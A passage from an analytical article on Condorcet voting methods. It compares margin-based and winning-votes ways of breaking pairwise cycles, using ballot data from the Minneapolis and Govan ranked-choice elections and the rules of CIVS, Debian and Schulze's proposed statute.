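| Arab | Worlobah | 756 |
| Arab | None | 1,572 |
| Gordon | Arab | 801 |
| Gordon | Worlobah | 1,177 |
| Gordon | None | 822 |
| Worlobah | Arab | 1,088 |
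| Worlobah | Gordon | 1,299 |
| Worlobah | None | 492 |

The defeats again form a cycle:

| Candidate | Defeat | Margin | Winning votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arab | by Worlobah, 4,056–4,037 | **19** | 4,056 |
| Gordon | by Arab, 4,324–4,099 | 225 | 4,324 |
| Worlobah | by Gordon, 3,708–3,635 | 73 | **3,708** |

Minimax elects Arab with margins and Worlobah, the actual winner, with winning votes.

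(The published tallies differ slightly. McCune and McCune print 4,098 votes for Gordon against Arab, but their ballots add up to 4,099. Ding and colleagues have Worlobah ahead of Arab by only 15, because they count two ballots as Arab over Worlobah that the other table has the other way around. Neither difference affects the result.)

About 32% of the 8,915 voters (2,886) ranked only one of the three candidates. Arab's supporters did this most often, with nearly half (1,572 of 3,236) ranking only him, compared with 17% of Worlobah's supporters ranking only her. Arab's supporters who ranked no one else added no votes to the contest between Gordon and Worlobah, so Gordon's victory over Worlobah has the fewest winning votes.

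Some of the blanks were forced, because Minneapolis let voters rank only three candidates. Someone who ranked Anderson, Gaskin and Arab had no space left for Gordon or Worlobah. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) points out that the cycle might disappear if voters could have ranked all five, which makes the Oakland election a cleaner example of a cycle. The data of Ding and colleagues include one other American case, presumably Oakland, in which the two weights agree. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025) describes Minneapolis as one of only two cases without a Condorcet winner, and compares it with Oakland.

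The treatment of blanks has an even larger effect under the Borda count. *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (2026) reports that Worlobah finishes last under the pessimistic model (raw counts) but first under the optimistic model, where Arab finishes last. Gordon finishes last under the averaged model (margins).

### Narrow defeats and missing preferences

In both elections, the winner under margins narrowly lost one pairwise contest. If 11 Govan voters who preferred Hunter to Dornan had reversed that preference, Dornan would have been the Condorcet winner. In Minneapolis, ten similar switches would have made Arab the Condorcet winner. These switches would have changed the winner under winning votes but not under margins.

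Switched votes could also change the winner under margins. In Minneapolis, Worlobah would have won if 28 voters who ranked Arab over Worlobah had reversed that order. In Govan, Hunter would have won if 33 voters who ranked Dornan over Hunter had done the same.

These elections offer little support for the argument that winning votes protect absolute majorities, because none of the six victories has an absolute majority behind it. The largest in Minneapolis has the support of 4,324 of 8,915 voters, and the largest in Govan has 3,654 of 9,560. Winning votes select Flanagan and Worlobah only by comparing the sizes of groups that are each less than half the electorate.

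The other argument for caution was that voters may have preferences they left off their ballots, and that these would make the winning-votes winner a Condorcet winner. In Govan, Flanagan would be a Condorcet winner only if at least 1,562 of the 2,521 Hunter-only voters (62%) preferred Flanagan to Dornan, assuming all had a preference and no other ballots changed. But the Hunter voters who did compare the two preferred Dornan by 486 to 381.

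Worlobah would need 823 of the 1,572 voters who ranked only Arab, or just over 52%. Among Arab's voters who compared Gordon and Worlobah, 908 preferred Gordon and 756 preferred Worlobah. The available preferences therefore favor Gordon, but they don't rule out a hidden majority for Worlobah, because people who leave candidates unranked may have different views from those who rank them.

If the silent voters were evenly divided, a little under half of them in each election could make the weights agree by ranking the other two candidates. In Govan, Dornan would also win under winning votes if 1,174 of the Hunter-only voters ranked the other two, half each way. In Minneapolis, 698 of the Arab-only voters could do the same for Arab.

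*BallotRank* (2026), which proposes another way to resolve cycles, also ranks Arab first in Minneapolis. Its calculation starts from the margins, so its ranking is not independent evidence that margins are the right weight.

### What rules in use prescribe

Organizations that adopt a Condorcet method must also choose a weight, which the method's name doesn't always specify. The last two columns of this table show the result each version would give with the ballots from Govan and Minneapolis.

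| Version | Which defeat is stronger | Govan | Minneapolis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tideman's original Ranked Pairs | Larger margin | Dornan | Arab |
| CIVS default, Minimax-PM | Larger margin, then higher ratio | Dornan | Arab |
| CIVS Ranked Pairs | More votes in favor, then fewer against | Flanagan | Worlobah |
| Debian | More votes in favor, then fewer against | Flanagan | Worlobah |
| Schulze's proposed statute | Larger margin | Dornan | Arab |

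CIVS shows the results under several rules, so a single poll can display both winners. It advises organizers to choose a rule in advance to avoid arguments.

CIVS justifies Minimax by saying that it finds the candidate who could become the Condorcet winner with the fewest additional ballots. Minimax does this only when the weights are margins. In Govan, Dornan needs 22 new first-place ballots, Hunter needs 87, and Flanagan, who wins when the weights are winning votes, needs 603. In Minneapolis, Arab needs 20, Worlobah 74 and Gordon 226.

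Debian's developers adopted their version of the Schulze method in June 2003 by 144 votes to 16, according to Schulze. Debian's current constitution (2022) gives no reason for ranking defeats by votes in favor.

Debian uses a different measure, the ratio of votes, for proposals that need a supermajority. Under a 2:1 requirement, at least twice as many voters must prefer the proposal to the default option, usually "none of the above", as prefer the default to it. A 40–15 result passes that test and a 60–40 result fails it. If the same two results were defeats in a cycle, Debian's rule would treat 60–40 as the stronger one because more voters are on the winning side. The two tests have different purposes, so they do not contradict each other.

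The proposed statutory rules at the end of Schulze's October 2026 manuscript instead use margins and let voters leave candidates unranked, so the choice of weight can affect the result.

The appendix gives no reason for the choice, and its worked example is the 21-voter election discussed earlier, where both weights give the same result. An organization whose bylaws specify only "the Schulze method" therefore still has to decide between Schulze's statutory wording and Debian's, preferably before it has to count ballots like Govan's.
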